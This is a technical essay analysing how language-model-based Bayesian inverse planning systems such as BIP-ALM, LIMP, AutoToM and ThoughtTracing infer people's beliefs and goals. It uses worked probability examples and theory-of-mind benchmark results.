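The prompt also contains the true state, although in a POMDP the state should affect an action only through the person's belief. The model needs some of this information, such as where the person is standing, but the contents of closed containers can mislead it. In another example, Karen opens an oven with a plate in it, and the model rates this as more probable if she wants a plate than if she wants a salmon. But if she has not yet looked inside, the plate gives her no reason to choose the oven. With LLaMA 2, BIP-ALM answered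 88% of the short true-belief questions correctly and 68% of the matching false-belief ones, a gap we would expect if the model used information the person didn't have.

### Two goals with the same first step

Karen then closes the oven and leaves the plate. An exact calculation can use Mia's case instead. Mia opens the drawer, where her keys lie in plain view, and closes it without taking them. Does she want her keys or her scarf?

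| Mia's action | Probability if she wants her keys | Probability if she wants her scarf | Ratio, scarf to keys | Probability of the scarf so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the drawer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Closes it and leaves the keys | 0.05 | 0.90 | 18 | 0.95 |

Opening the drawer fits both of Mia's possible goals equally well, so it isn't evidence for either. Closing it without taking the keys is strong evidence that she doesn't want them, but only because she could have taken them. The 0.05 is the probability that she leaves the keys if she wants them, since she would then take them 95% of the time.

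A judge given only "Mia closes the drawer" may rate the action as likely under either goal. If it scores the action at 0.80 for the keys and 0.95 for the scarf, the ratio is 1.2 and the scarf's probability is 0.54. BIP-ALM's combined ratio for Karen's two actions was 1.32 in favour of the salmon, or about 57%, so it got the answer right by a small margin.

Detours depend on alternatives in the same way. A common policy in inverse planning makes costly actions less probable:

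P(a | b, g) = exp(−β · cost(a)) / Σ exp(−β · cost(a′))

The sum runs over all available actions a′. The cost is the length of the shortest route to the goal that starts with the action, and β sets how strongly the person avoids extra effort. Suppose Mia can reach the kitchen directly in 5 metres or through the living room in 12, and β is 0.3 per metre. If she wants something from the kitchen, she goes through the living room with probability 0.11. If she wants a book from the living room, she goes there with probability 0.95, so seeing her go there favours the book by almost 9 to 1.

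If the direct door is locked, the living room is the only way to the kitchen, so the 0.11 becomes 1 and the same walk no longer favours the book. AutoToM's basic action prompt contains a goal, a belief and an action, so its judge cannot distinguish the two cases unless the belief mentions the locked door.

### LIMP and AutoToM: labels for actions and words

Shi, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *MuMA-ToM*, extended the approach to two people with LIMP. A hypothesis H now has three parts: what a person believes about the state, whether she wants to help, hinder or act independently, and what she thinks the other person wants. The calculation covers speech as well as movement:

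P(H | what both people did and said) ∝ P(H) · Π P(aₜ | history, H) · P(uₜ | history, H)

Here aₜ and uₜ are the person's action and utterance at step t, and the history covers both people. As written, the formula needs the probability of each action among all possible actions, and of each utterance among everything the person could have said. GPT-4o does not provide the probability of an arbitrary sentence, so Shi and colleagues asked it to choose between "A) Likely" and "B) Unlikely" and used the probability of the token A. Unlike BIP-ALM, this method therefore scores each action without making it compete with other actions.

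LIMP's prompt includes the initial state, earlier actions and the other person's words. In one example, a woman has just put a potato in the fridge. GPT-4o judges that if she wants to hinder a man looking for a potato, she is unlikely to tell him it is in the fridge. Shi and colleagues argue that this direction is easier for language models, which can produce a lie from a belief and a motive more reliably than they can recognise the motive behind a lie. GPT-4o answered 53.2% of the benchmark's questions correctly when given a correct list of actions, while LIMP reached 76.6% with actions it had to extract itself.

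AutoToM uses the same two labels, but one of its prompts again includes an alternative, with the model judging whether one action "is a better immediate action than" another. This suits questions whose answer options are actions. In the example of Mia's drawer, the prompt could compare taking the keys with closing the drawer. Taking the keys should score much higher if she wants her keys, and closing the drawer should score much higher if she wants her scarf. If those are the only two actions, the score is already one action's share of the probability between them.

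The instruction to count anything possible as likely suits this prompt badly, since either action could be the better one. A judge might give 0.9 to "taking is better than closing" and 0.6 to the reverse, which give odds of 9 and 0.67 for taking the keys. The geometric mean of these odds is about 2.4, or a probability of 0.71. Asking in both orders reveals the contradiction but requires a second call. Someone also still has to supply the action that the person did not take.

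### How much of the answer is already in the prompt

LIMP's scoring prompt includes a person's social goal, but GPT-4o must infer what a helper or hinderer would do. This inference requires a capable model. When Shi and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 8B for this step, accuracy fell from 76.6% to 33.0%, about the rate expected from guessing among three options. The smaller model failed particularly on questions about hindering.

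Zhang and colleagues wrote the behaviour into AutoToM's prompts instead:

- A helper brings an object to where the other person wants it, and leaves it alone if it is already there.
- A hinderer takes an object away from where the other person wants it, and is unlikely to bring it there.
- A helper's words strictly reflect her belief.
- A hinderer's words differ from her belief.

GPT-4o can answer some questions by doing little more than matching places and applying these rules. In one MuMA-ToM story, David puts a book on a desk and Sarah moves it to the coffee table. The options are that (1) she thought David wanted it on the desk and moved it to help, (2) she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it to hinder, or (3) she thought he wanted it on the coffee table and moved it to help. The rule for helpers excludes the first option and the rule for hinderers excludes the second,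 leaving the third.

The task is even narrower for speech. Given a belief, a goal and an utterance, the judge needs to check whether the utterance matches the belief, and reverse the answer if the speaker is a hinderer. This requires understanding language, because people can describe the same place in many ways, but little insight into motives.

The program that generated MuMA-ToM's stories also follows the speech rule, so a hinderer who is asked a question gives an answer that contradicts her own belief. Another instruction in AutoToM's prompt covers mental states containing the phrase "When giving information", and many of the benchmark's answer options begin with that phrase. High accuracy on MuMA-ToM is therefore weak evidence that the rules describe people outside the benchmark.

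*UserHarness* (2026) uses a related rule. A message supports an intention to help if it directs the listener to the object's actual location, and an intention to hinder if it directs them away from it. AutoToM instead compares the message with the speaker's belief about the location. The two rules agree when the speaker knows where the object is. If a well-meaning speaker is mistaken, the message supports an intention to help only under AutoToM's rule.

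### Where the rules fail

A hinderer may tell the truth to keep someone's trust, or because a lie would be too easy to check. Suppose Mia asks Tom where her keys are, and he correctly answers that they are in the drawer. In this example, helpers tell the truth 95% of the time and hinderers 30%. With even priors, his answer lowers the chance that he is hindering from 0.5 to 0.24. A judge that follows the rule that helpers tell the truth and hinderers lie might score his answer at 0.98 for a helper and 0.02 for a hinderer, which would lower the chance to 0.02.

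Tom then hurries to the drawer and pockets the keys, which is 20 times as probable if he is hindering. The chance that he is hindering should rise to 0.86, but it reaches only 0.29 if the product still includes the rule's score for his answer.

A liar also has many false answers to choose from. Suppose a home has nine hiding places and Tom says the keys are in the basket. If he believes this and wants to help, he will say "basket". If he knows they are in the drawer and wants to hinder, he has eight false answers available, so he says "basket" with a probability of about 1/8. The likelihood ratio favours an honest mistake by 8 to 1, but a judge following AutoToM's rules can rate Tom's answer as likely under both explanations. MuMA-ToM mostly avoids this problem because its questions specify the speaker's motive or knowledge and ask about the rest.

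AutoToM's basic action prompt also includes the rule that a hinderer's action is likely only when it differs from the hinderer's belief. This makes sense for giving directions, since a hinderer would send someone to the wrong place. But if Tom believes the keys are in the drawer and wants to hide them, he has to open the drawer, and the rule would make that action unlikely.

For everyone else, the prompt makes any action that does not align with the person's belief very unlikely. That is too strict for a person who is exploring. Suppose Mia thinks there is a 60% chance the keys are in the drawer and a 40% chance they are in the basket, but checking the drawer takes 10 seconds and checking the basket takes 2. Starting with the drawer takes 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 10.8 seconds on average, and starting with the basket takes 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 8. It is therefore sensible for Mia to check the basket first,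 even though she thinks the keys are probably in the drawer. Under the prompt's rule, this would be evidence that she believes they are in the basket.

One defence is that every inverse planner has to assume some policy. Without one, Mia's actions are compatible with any goal, as in the example of the woman who wants to avoid finding her keys. BIP-ALM learned its policy from recorded behaviour, and LIMP relies on what GPT-4o learned from text. AutoToM has the advantage of stating part of its policy in sentences that anyone can read and change.

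A planner might define a hinderer as someone who gains when the other person loses, then calculate what such a person would do in each situation. The hinderer would lie, stay silent, hide things or occasionally tell the truth, depending on what worked to their advantage. A rule that hinderers contradict their beliefs is a less flexible policy because it fixes one tactic in advance.

Researchers can also test whether a model's assumed policy agrees with its own conclusions. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) describes a test that gives the model the belief or desire it inferred from an action, then checks whether the model predicts that action. The same check would suit a likelihood judge. If AutoToM concludes that Mia wants her keys, its judge should also rate it as likely that she takes them when she sees them.

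### What the two benchmarks reward

MMToM-QA contains 600 questions about 134 videos of simulated people searching an apartment, with an average of 36 actions per video. Half are about what a person believes given a goal, and half are about the goal. Jin and colleagues produced the answers using an ideal observer that had access to the simulated person's observations and planner and ruled out goals and beliefs that did not fit. MuMA-ToM has 900 questions about 225 interactions between two people, divided equally among beliefs about objects, social goals, and beliefs about the other person's goal.

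| System | MMToM-QA, beliefs | MMToM-QA, goals | MuMA-ToM, beliefs | MuMA-ToM, social goals | MuMA-ToM, beliefs about goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone, from Zhang and colleagues | 55.67% | 32.33% | 85.33% | 57.00% | 48.33% |
| BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 | 80.3% | 73.3% | 41.2% | 34.1% | 30.6% |
| LIMP with GPT-4o | – | – | 93.4% | 67.7% | 68.7% |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o, February 2025 | 88.67% | 62.33% | 88.33% | 77.00% | 79.00% |
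| People | 97.5% | 88.5% | 98.9% | 94.4% | 87.1% |

BIP-ALM scored 33.9% overall on MuMA-ToM, no better than guessing. This is unsurprising because it has no variable for helping or for someone else's goal. AutoToM's score on the same benchmark also fell from 81.44% to 50.78% when Zhang and colleagues restricted it to a single-person model. The full AutoToM scores about 5 points lower than LIMP on beliefs and 9 to 10 points higher on the two kinds of question about motives. AutoToM's written rules may explain part of that lead, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it without them.

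The questions in MMToM-QA may explain why AutoToM's scores on beliefs and goals differ by 26 points. In 200 of the 300 belief questions, the person is about to open a container, and the correct answer is always that she thinks the object is inside, whether or not it is there. AutoToM's rule that people act according to their beliefs gives this answer.

The answers to goal questions more often depend on what a person did not do. She may have walked past one of the two candidate objects or, like Karen, closed a container without taking what was in it. GPT-4 got 2.7% of the questions like Karen's right from text alone, apparently because it assumed that the person wanted something in the container she had opened. People also did worse on goal questions than on belief questions, but only by 9 points.

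Using every step instead of only the last one raised AutoToM's score on MMToM-QA only from 74.33% to 76.50%, while the average number of model calls rose from about 13 to 117. The small gain would make sense if AutoToM's judge scored earlier actions as nearly equally likely under both goals, since multiplying in more of them would then add little. The published averages cannot confirm this because they combine belief and goal questions.

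BIP-ALM has a much smaller gap, and much of the reason is its training. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the small models on 20,000 examples from 1,000 separate simulated videos. Each example pairs a state, belief and goal with the next action. For LLaMA 2, this raised accuracy on questions like Karen's from 29.3% to 72.0%. The model already spread its probability over alternative actions before fine-tuning, but to answer well it also had to learn that these people pick up what they want when they see it.

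The training and test videos come from the same generator, so BIP-ALM could have learned patterns specific to one planning program. Jin and colleagues checked this with 40 new videos in which three people steered the characters through unfamiliar apartments. BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 scored 77.0%, about the same as on the main test, so what it learned also applied to human decisions, at least in household searches.

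### A large model corrected by a small one

Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, kept BIP-ALM's calculation and replaced its action model. Large models have more general knowledge, but training them is expensive. The new planner trains a small model on household behaviour and transfers the resulting change to a large one:

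P(a) = P_large(a) · P_tuned(a) / P_untuned(a) / Z

All the probabilities are conditional on the same state, belief and goal. P_untuned comes from the small model before training, and P_tuned comes from it after training. Z rescales the results so that they add up to one.

In the earlier example, Mia wants her keys and has just seen them in the drawer. Suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.5 each to taking them and closing the drawer. Training raised the small model's probability for taking them from 0.4 to 0.9 and lowered its probability for closing the drawer from 0.6 to 0.1. Multiplying each of the large model's probabilities by the small model's after-to-before ratio gives 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.4 = 1.125 and 0.5 × 0.1 / 0.6 = 0.083, which rescale to 0.93 and 0.07. Closing the drawer is now strong evidence against the keys being her goal, as it was in the exact calculation.

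The correction helped most on questions like Karen's, raising Llama 3.1 405B's score from about 21% to about 76%. Across MMToM-QA, the corrected model scored 87.1% on belief questions and 76.9% on goal questions. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues report 81.3% overall, which is the average over the seven question types. Weighting every question equally, as Jin and colleagues did, gives 82.0%.

Training mattered more than size. The 405B model scored 69.4% without the correction, while a trained Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters scored 77.2% on its own. A corrected Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters reached 82.0%, slightly above the corrected 405B model's 81.3%. The 405B version stayed near 80% when the researchers moved the stories from apartments to settings such as a medieval castle and outer space. The method requires token probabilities for chosen actions from both models, which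 rules out many commercial models.

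## Generating, pruning and comparing the hypotheses

Even if a judge scores every observation and action correctly, the posterior can be wrong, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the hypotheses on the list and leaves none for any that are missing. In AutoToM, GPT-4o writes that list. A benchmark question usually names the beliefs or goals to compare, but GPT-4o still has to supply the observations and other hidden variables behind them. Outside a benchmark, it may have to supply the beliefs or goals too.

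### A belief that nobody proposed

A hypothesis that is missing from the list has a posterior of zero, whatever the evidence. Suppose Mia walks past the drawer and the basket and reaches into her coat pocket. The list contains only the drawer belief and the basket belief, which give this action probabilities of 0.05 and 0.02. Both explain the action badly, but after rescaling, the drawer belief has a posterior of 0.71. If the list had also included the belief that the keys are in the coat, with a likelihood of 0.9, the posterior would have been 0.93 for the coat belief and 0.05 for the drawer belief.

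Before rescaling, neither score is above 0.05, a sign that the hypotheses may all be poor. A program could generate more hypotheses whenever every score is low. But AutoToM tests whether an answer is good enough using only the rescaled probabilities, which add up to one however bad the hypotheses are.

Adding "Mia believes something else" to the list doesn't help much, because it makes no definite prediction and so has no definite likelihood. A judge that scores each action separately would probably accept almost any action under that hypothesis, as it did with "no idea".

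AutoToM's prompt for beliefs allows GPT-4o to propose improbable hypotheses as long as they are relevant, and requires replacements for rejected hypotheses to be very different. This makes the list less likely to miss a belief. The prompt for observations requires hypotheses to fit the known facts "perfectly", so that a person with that observation would act as the story describes. The resulting list therefore tends to leave out rival observations that the action should be evidence against.

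### The same belief twice

If the list contains only the drawer and basket beliefs, the drawer belief has a probability of 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.90 after Mia opens one drawer. If GPT-4o also writes "Mia thinks the basket has her keys in it", that probability falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1), or 0.82, with no new evidence about Mia. It falls because the paraphrase doubles the prior of the basket belief.

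Duplicates also distort the probabilities when they occur in variables that don't appear in the question. When Mia came home and the judge accepted both candidate observations at 0.90, the drawer belief had a probability of 0.50. If the list includes "Mia sees that the keys are in the basket" in two wordings, that probability falls to 0.35.

The error can also favor the hypothesis that the evidence supports. A model that has just read that Mia opened the drawer might write three versions of the drawer belief and one of the basket belief. If the judge scores each drawer version 0.9 and the basket version 0.1, the totals give odds of 2.7 to 0.1, or 27 to 1, when the correct odds are 9 to 1. The opened drawer is counted twice because it affects both which hypotheses the model proposes and how the judge scores them.

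A program can ask a model which hypotheses mean the same thing and merge them, although ten hypotheses already make 45 pairs to compare. Overlapping hypotheses are harder to handle, because Bayes' rule needs hypotheses that exclude one another. For example, "the keys are in the hall" and "the keys are in the drawer" mean different things, but both can be true if the drawer is in the hall.

### Beliefs that are nearly the same

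In the February 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that AutoToM's likelihoods can become inaccurate when several hypotheses are similar. They left this out of the limitations in the NeurIPS version, but the judge still answers a separate yes-or-no question about each hypothesis.

Suppose one hypothesis is that Mia is certain the keys are in the drawer, and another is that she thinks they are probably there. The probability that she opens the drawer first is 0.9 under the first hypothesis and 0.6 under the second. A model could reasonably label the action "likely" in both cases, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1 instead of 1.5. If she opens the drawer first on ten mornings, the exact ratio grows to about 58, but the ratio from the labels is still 1. The model's probabilities for the token "likely" could in principle separate the two hypotheses, but if they are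 0.95 and 0.93, a change of wording could reverse their order.

A judge could instead see both hypotheses in one prompt and say which makes the action more probable. This would rank similar hypotheses, but it wouldn't measure how much more probable one makes the action than the other. A perfect judge would choose the same hypothesis every time, whether it made the action 1.5 or 150 times as probable.

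Often the program doesn't need to separate the neighbours. If the two drawer hypotheses each get 0.3 and the basket belief gets 0.4, the basket belief has the highest single score, even though the probability that Mia expects the keys in the drawer is 0.6. For a question about the container, the program should add the scores of the two drawer hypotheses before choosing.

### Dropping hypotheses early

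AutoToM reduces the number of model calls by dropping hypotheses that score very low in local conditionals where only one variable is uncertain. For example, with four hypotheses about the observation, four about the belief, and one known earlier belief, judging every combination takes 16 calls. Dropping three of the observation hypotheses reduces this to four calls.

Dropping a hypothesis early is safe only if later evidence could not have made it likely again. Suppose Mia opens the drawer first one morning and the basket first on the next three, with the same belief throughout. A program that reads the mornings in order and drops the basket belief after its first score of 0.1 cannot restore it, even though the next three mornings support it.

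| Hypotheses in the calculation | Drawer belief | Basket belief | No idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer and basket, nothing dropped | 0.01 | 0.99 | – |
| Drawer and basket, basket dropped after the first morning | 1.00 | – | – |
| All three, nothing dropped | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| All three, basket dropped after the first morning | 0.01 | – | 0.99 |

With two hypotheses, pruning makes the program certain of a belief that should have a probability of 0.01. With three hypotheses, the evidence for the basket belief counts towards "no idea" instead. AutoToM works backwards from the latest step, so an uncharacteristic last action would do the most harm.

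In the February 2025 version of the paper, pruning raised AutoToM's average accuracy slightly, from 80.15% to 80.93%. Without pruning, AutoToM used 53% more tokens. The NeurIPS version reports a similar result and also tests AutoToM's other parts.

| Version of AutoToM (NeurIPS 2025) | Average accuracy | Tokens per question | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 82.43% | 10,000 | 27.0 |
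| No pruning | 81.15% | 15,300 | 43.6 |
| Same POMDP for every question | 72.59% | 13,100 | 30.3 |
| No added variables | 77.49% | 9,300 | 23.8 |
| Last step only | 69.11% | 6,700 | 16.0 |
| Every step | 77.92% | 19,000 | 47.3 |

Pruning raised accuracy by 3.0 points on Hi-ToM and 2.2 on MMToM-QA. It changed accuracy by less than one point on the other three benchmarks, with a slight drop on MuMA-ToM. In exact inference, discarding a possible hypothesis cannot improve accuracy on average, so if the gain is real, the most likely reason is that some low scores should have been even lower. An observation that is practically impossible but scores 0.10 keeps adding weight to the wrong belief until the program removes it. We can't tell from the averages how often pruning removed a correct hypothesis.

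### Accepting an answer because it is confident

AutoToM's stopping rule, which combines the entropy of an answer with a penalty for hidden variables, can be written as a utility:

U = −H − 0.02n

H is the entropy and n is the number of hidden variables in the model. AutoToM accepts the answer if U is at least −0.693, which is almost exactly the negative entropy of an even split between two answers. With two possible answers, the entropy therefore has to be lower than that of an even split by at least the penalty for the hidden variables.

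AutoToM's first model had two hidden variables and gave a probability of 0.50 that Kavya, the florist, believed the roses were fresh. The entropy was 0.693 and the penalty 0.04, so the utility was −0.733 and AutoToM continued to a second model. That model had three hidden variables and gave a probability of 0.97. The entropy fell to 0.135, the utility rose to −0.195, and AutoToM accepted the answer.

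It would have accepted a much weaker one. Three hidden variables add a penalty of 0.06, so the entropy can be at most 0.633. With two options, the leading one then needs a probability of about 0.67, the same threshold as in Mark's search for the salmon. With one hidden variable, 0.60 is enough. With three hidden variables and three options, the leading option needs about 0.80 if the other two share the remainder equally.

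Entropy is the same whichever option has the higher probability, so if faulty scores had given 0.97 to Kavya believing that the roses were damaged, the utility would still have been −0.195. When AutoToM wrongly concluded that the chef Kofi believed there was tomato paste in his soup, the explanation it generated described that belief as "highly probable".

The rule also favours confident errors when AutoToM chooses which variable to add, because AutoToM picks the one that raises the utility most. If adding a goal would give the correct answer a probability of 0.75, and adding an observation would give a wrong answer a probability of 0.95, AutoToM would add the observation. A variable that correctly made the answer less certain would lower the utility, so AutoToM would leave it out.

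The standard for stopping gets harder to meet as AutoToM works back through a story, because n counts the hidden variables at every step in the model. At 35 hidden variables the penalty is 0.70, and even complete certainty does not meet the standard.

Stopping early still seems to help on average. The version that always used every step scored 4.5 points lower than the full system and used almost twice as many tokens. More evidence should improve an exact calculation on average, so this drop suggests that errors in the scores build up from step to step. Stopping at the first confident answer limits that build-up, but that answer is sometimes wrong.

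### Revising the list as evidence arrives

Sequential Monte Carlo is an older statistical method for updating a limited set of hypotheses as evidence comes in. It keeps a fixed number of weighted hypotheses, called particles, like the imagined futures in Xu and Fekri's planning system. After each piece of evidence, the program multiplies each particle's weight by the probability of that evidence under the hypothesis, then rescales the weights. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set at random in proportion to the weights, which copies strong hypotheses and removes weak ones. It then alters the copies so that the set doesn't end up with only one hypothesis.

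The usual test for when to redraw is the effective sample size, 1 / Σ w². Three equal weights give 3, and a single dominant weight gives about 1. A common rule is to redraw when the effective sample size falls below half the number of particles, which here is 1.5. After Mia had opened the drawer on three mornings, the exact posteriors were 0.85, 0.001 and 0.15, which give an effective sample size of about 1.3. In three independent draws, "no idea" has a 38% chance of surviving, and the basket belief has almost no chance.

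Redrawing can lose a true hypothesis, as pruning can, but it doesn't always remove the same kind. A particle with a tenth of the total weight gets a tenth of the places on average, so redrawing isn't systematically biased against it. *Syntactic Control of Language Models by Posterior Inference* (2025), which uses the method to steer the grammar of generated sentences, adds the condition that a particle's early score must not be zero if it could still score well later, which rules out a hard cutoff.

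In *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024), the particles are rules in plain English. The main task was a version of Zendo, a game in which a player builds scenes from coloured blocks to discover a hidden rule, such as "the majority of blocks is red". After each experiment, GPT-4 Turbo rewrites the rules that fit worst and leaves the best ones alone. A program checks each rule against the scenes by running it as code. The weight of a proposed rule h is, in simplified form:

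w(h) ∝ P(h) · P(all evidence so far | h) / q(h)

Here q(h) is the probability that the language model would propose the rule h. Dividing by q(h) corrects the double counting in Mia's list, because a rule that the model is three times as likely to propose gets a third of the weight each time it appears.

This method predicted 6.55 of 8 test scenes correctly on average. Revising rules in batches, with all the experiments considered together, scored 6.18, people scored 5.26, and a language model playing directly scored 4.60. In a second task, about which objects set off a machine, the method completely solved 7 of 20 puzzles, and the batch method with revision solved 3.

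The best-scoring version treated each rule as having no exceptions, so a single scene that contradicted a rule gave that rule a likelihood of zero. That is reasonable for Zendo, where the hidden rules have no exceptions. A version that allowed exceptions scored only 5.35 but matched the pattern of human successes and errors much better. Mia sometimes absent-mindedly opens the wrong container, so a program that infers her beliefs needs to allow exceptions too.

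In *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, Zhang, Lian and Li (2026) allow for mistakes by giving a correct prediction a likelihood of 0.95 and a wrong one 0.05. One mistake lowers a hypothesis's score by a factor of 19 relative to a rival that was right, and the hypothesis can catch up as soon as the rival makes a mistake.

Their tests also show how much the weights can matter. In one test, a model had to learn from examples that a number gets the label 1 when the sum of its digits is even. Sequential Monte Carlo reached 100% accuracy in every run. When five independently trained hypotheses voted with equal weight, accuracy averaged 67.2%, because the wrong ones outvoted the right ones. Zhang, Lian and Li tested a related method in which a revision that lowers the likelihood replaces the old hypothesis only some of the time. Removing that check lowered accuracy by 22.2 percentage points on the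 same task. These weights came from known correct labels, but a judge of Mia's beliefs has no such labels, so its weights can be wrong too.

A small set of particles can also make the answer depend on the order of the evidence. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues, 2026) models an experiment in which people saw numbers from an unknown category. After 30, 31 and 33, people tended to settle on "numbers around 30" and to stay with it when 24, 21, 36 and 39 followed. When 31 came near the end instead, they settled on multiples of three and ignored the exception. The sampler reproduced both results. People who were memorising other numbers at the same time held on to their early guesses more strongly, and cutting the sampler from 70 particles to 20 reproduced this too. The sampler therefore succeeds as a model of human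 thinking, but it departs from exact inference, which would give the same posterior for both orders.

AutoToM uses sequential Monte Carlo when it has to infer a goal while someone is still acting. Zhang and colleagues tested this in simulated homes, where a helper watched and tried to assist another agent that was setting a table or putting away groceries. The helper made the task 27.7% faster with AutoToM, 6.8% faster when GPT-4o inferred the goal directly, and 6.3% faster when the helper guessed a goal at random. The researchers did not run this test on AutoToM without sequential Monte Carlo, so its contribution is unknown.

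### ThoughtTracing

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, applied the idea to stories about people. Their system, ThoughtTracing, first has a language model split a story into states and one person's actions and infer what that person perceived. It then follows these steps:

1. The model writes four hypotheses about what the person is thinking, each with a weight of 1/4.
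2. At each later step, it updates every hypothesis using the story so far.
3. If the person acts or speaks, the model rates how likely that was under each hypothesis. It chooses from six options, from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)", and the program turns the ratings into weights that sum to one.
4. If the effective sample size is low, the program redraws the four hypotheses. If their wording is too similar, the model paraphrases them.
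5. The model summarises the weighted hypotheses for each step, and the summaries go back into the story before a model answers the question.

Kim and colleagues found that the six options were more accurate and more stable than token probabilities. The options also distinguish more degrees of likelihood than AutoToM's two labels, and one improbable action cannot eliminate a hypothesis.

ThoughtTracing's weights follow Bayes' rule less closely than its resemblance to sequential Monte Carlo suggests. The model sees the latest action when it updates a hypothesis, then rates that same action. ThoughtTracing also leaves out the division by q(h), because most companies' interfaces don't provide the necessary probabilities. The published formula sets each weight from the latest action alone, without multiplying by the previous weight. Over Mia's three mornings, the exact value for the drawer belief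 rises to 0.85, but the formula would give 0.60 each time unless the program redrew the hypotheses in between. Paraphrasing a duplicate hypothesis changes its wording but doesn't add a new possibility.

The table shows the results with GPT-4o. ParaphrasedToMi is a reworded version of ToMi, and the MMToM-QA test used 200 text-only questions with letters in place of the names of rooms and objects. The last two columns show how many points ThoughtTracing lost when Kim and colleagues made all the weights equal or removed the step that infers perceptions.

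| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | Step-by-step reasoning | ThoughtTracing | Both | Loss with equal weights | Loss without perceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaphrasedToMi | 59.5 | 67.0 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 4.2 | 16.2 |
| BigToM | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.8 | 99.2 | – | – |
| FANToM, all questions right | 11.1 | 40.7 | 41.5 | 54.7 | 0.0 | 17.0 |
| MMToM-QA | 56.5 | 56.0 | 60.0 | 69.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |

Most of ThoughtTracing's benefit came from writing down what the person perceived. Weighting the hypotheses added about four points on two benchmarks and nothing on FANToM. With ThoughtTracing, Llama 3.3 70B fell from 47% to 44% on MMToM-QA until Kim and colleagues added step-by-step reasoning, although they write that the method improved every model on every benchmark. Letting the models correct their earlier hypotheses at each update lowered eight of nine scores. Revision worked better in Zendo, where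 running the rules exposed bad revisions.

On MMToM-QA's goal questions, GPT-4o scored slightly lower with ThoughtTracing (37.8%) than without it (39.8%). Kim and colleagues read the errors and found that when a person repeatedly came across an object and left it, the models often proposed that she was looking for that object. GPT-4o made the same mistake about Karen and the chips. A good likelihood judge would score such a hypothesis low, but if all four hypotheses name the object, rescaling still divides all the probability among them.

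## Tests of the scores against an exact Bayesian calculation

Most of the evidence so far comes from benchmarks that check only which answer a system ranks first, but a few experiments check the probabilities themselves. In some, researchers write the rules of a small world and calculate the correct posterior from those rules. In others, they derive a posterior from the model's own probabilities. If a model has given the probability of each action under each hypothesis, Bayes' rule and a prior determine the posterior it should give for an observed action.

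A posterior can be wrong because the likelihoods are wrong or because of errors in the arithmetic that combines them. AutoToM does the arithmetic in ordinary code, so the most useful experiments for judging it are those that separate these two kinds of error.

### Measuring how far apart two posteriors are

The Pearson correlation, r, is 1 when two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line and about 0 when they have no linear relation. It ignores how spread out the numbers are, which is a serious weakness here. Rescaling Mia's scores gave posteriors of 0.47, 0.20 and 0.33, while the exact posteriors were 0.60, 0.07 and 0.33. Their correlation is 1.00, even though the drawer belief is about 2.4 times as probable as the basket belief in the first set and about 9 times as probable in the second.

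The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does register the difference:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p · log(p / q)

Here p is the exact posterior and q is the posterior under test. The KL divergence is 0 when they match, and it becomes very large when q assigns almost no probability to a hypothesis that is reasonably probable under p. The Jensen–Shannon divergence averages the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint, and with natural logarithms it is at most ln 2, or about 0.69. For Mia's rescaled scores it is 0.021, so a small value doesn't rule out a likelihood ratio that is wrong by a factor of nearly four.

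### Inferring where Bob wants to eat

The most direct test of likelihoods from a language model is in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, by Rebekah Gelpí, Eric Xue and William Cunningham. In the test, Bob wants lunch and can choose between Chinese, Mexican and Japanese restaurants, any of which may be closed. At first he can see only that the Chinese restaurant is open. He walks on until he sees that the Japanese restaurant is closed, then turns back and eats Chinese food. The sensible conclusion is that he likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican.

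In the first study, GPT-4o wrote 20 hypotheses about Bob's tastes, each with a prior probability of 5%. The researchers' system, LAIP, applied Bayes' rule to GPT-4o's action probabilities and gave the right hypothesis a posterior of 48.4%. When asked directly for the posterior, GPT-4o gave it 1.2%, below its prior. ReAct and Reflexion, two general methods for making models reason in steps, gave it 3.7% and 0.3%. Both methods raised the probability that Bob preferred Chinese food, because that was what he ate.

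If the Japanese restaurant was open and Bob still turned back, his behaviour no longer fitted any firm order of preference. LAIP then gave 0.3% to the Japanese-first hypothesis and a combined 41.8% to three hypotheses that describe Bob as random, changeable or not picky. The direct answer gave those three a combined 12.6%.

The second study compared seven models with an exact calculation on ten walks. The calculation assumes that Bob assigns a probability of 0.95 to an unseen restaurant being open, and that he makes a random move 1% of the time. He heads for an unseen favourite with probability 0.95 × 0.99, or about 0.94. If he liked Chinese food best, he would walk past the open Chinese restaurant only through a random move, with a probability of at most 0.01. Walking past it is therefore evidence of at least 94 to 1 against Chinese food being his favourite.

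In the table, "program" means the language model supplied the likelihoods and ordinary code computed the posterior. "Model" means the language model received the list of likelihoods and computed the posterior itself. "Direct" means it gave a posterior without either step.

| Language model | r, program | r, model | r, direct | Jensen–Shannon, program | Jensen–Shannon, model | Jensen–Shannon, direct |
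|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.943 | 0.971 | 0.219 | 0.015 | 0.011 | 0.112 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.960 | 0.923 | −0.099 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.742 | 0.521 | −0.099 | 0.068 | 0.086 | 0.150 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.680 | −0.056 | – | 0.107 | 0.173 | – |
| Mixtral | 0.639 | 0.242 | 0.056 | 0.087 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
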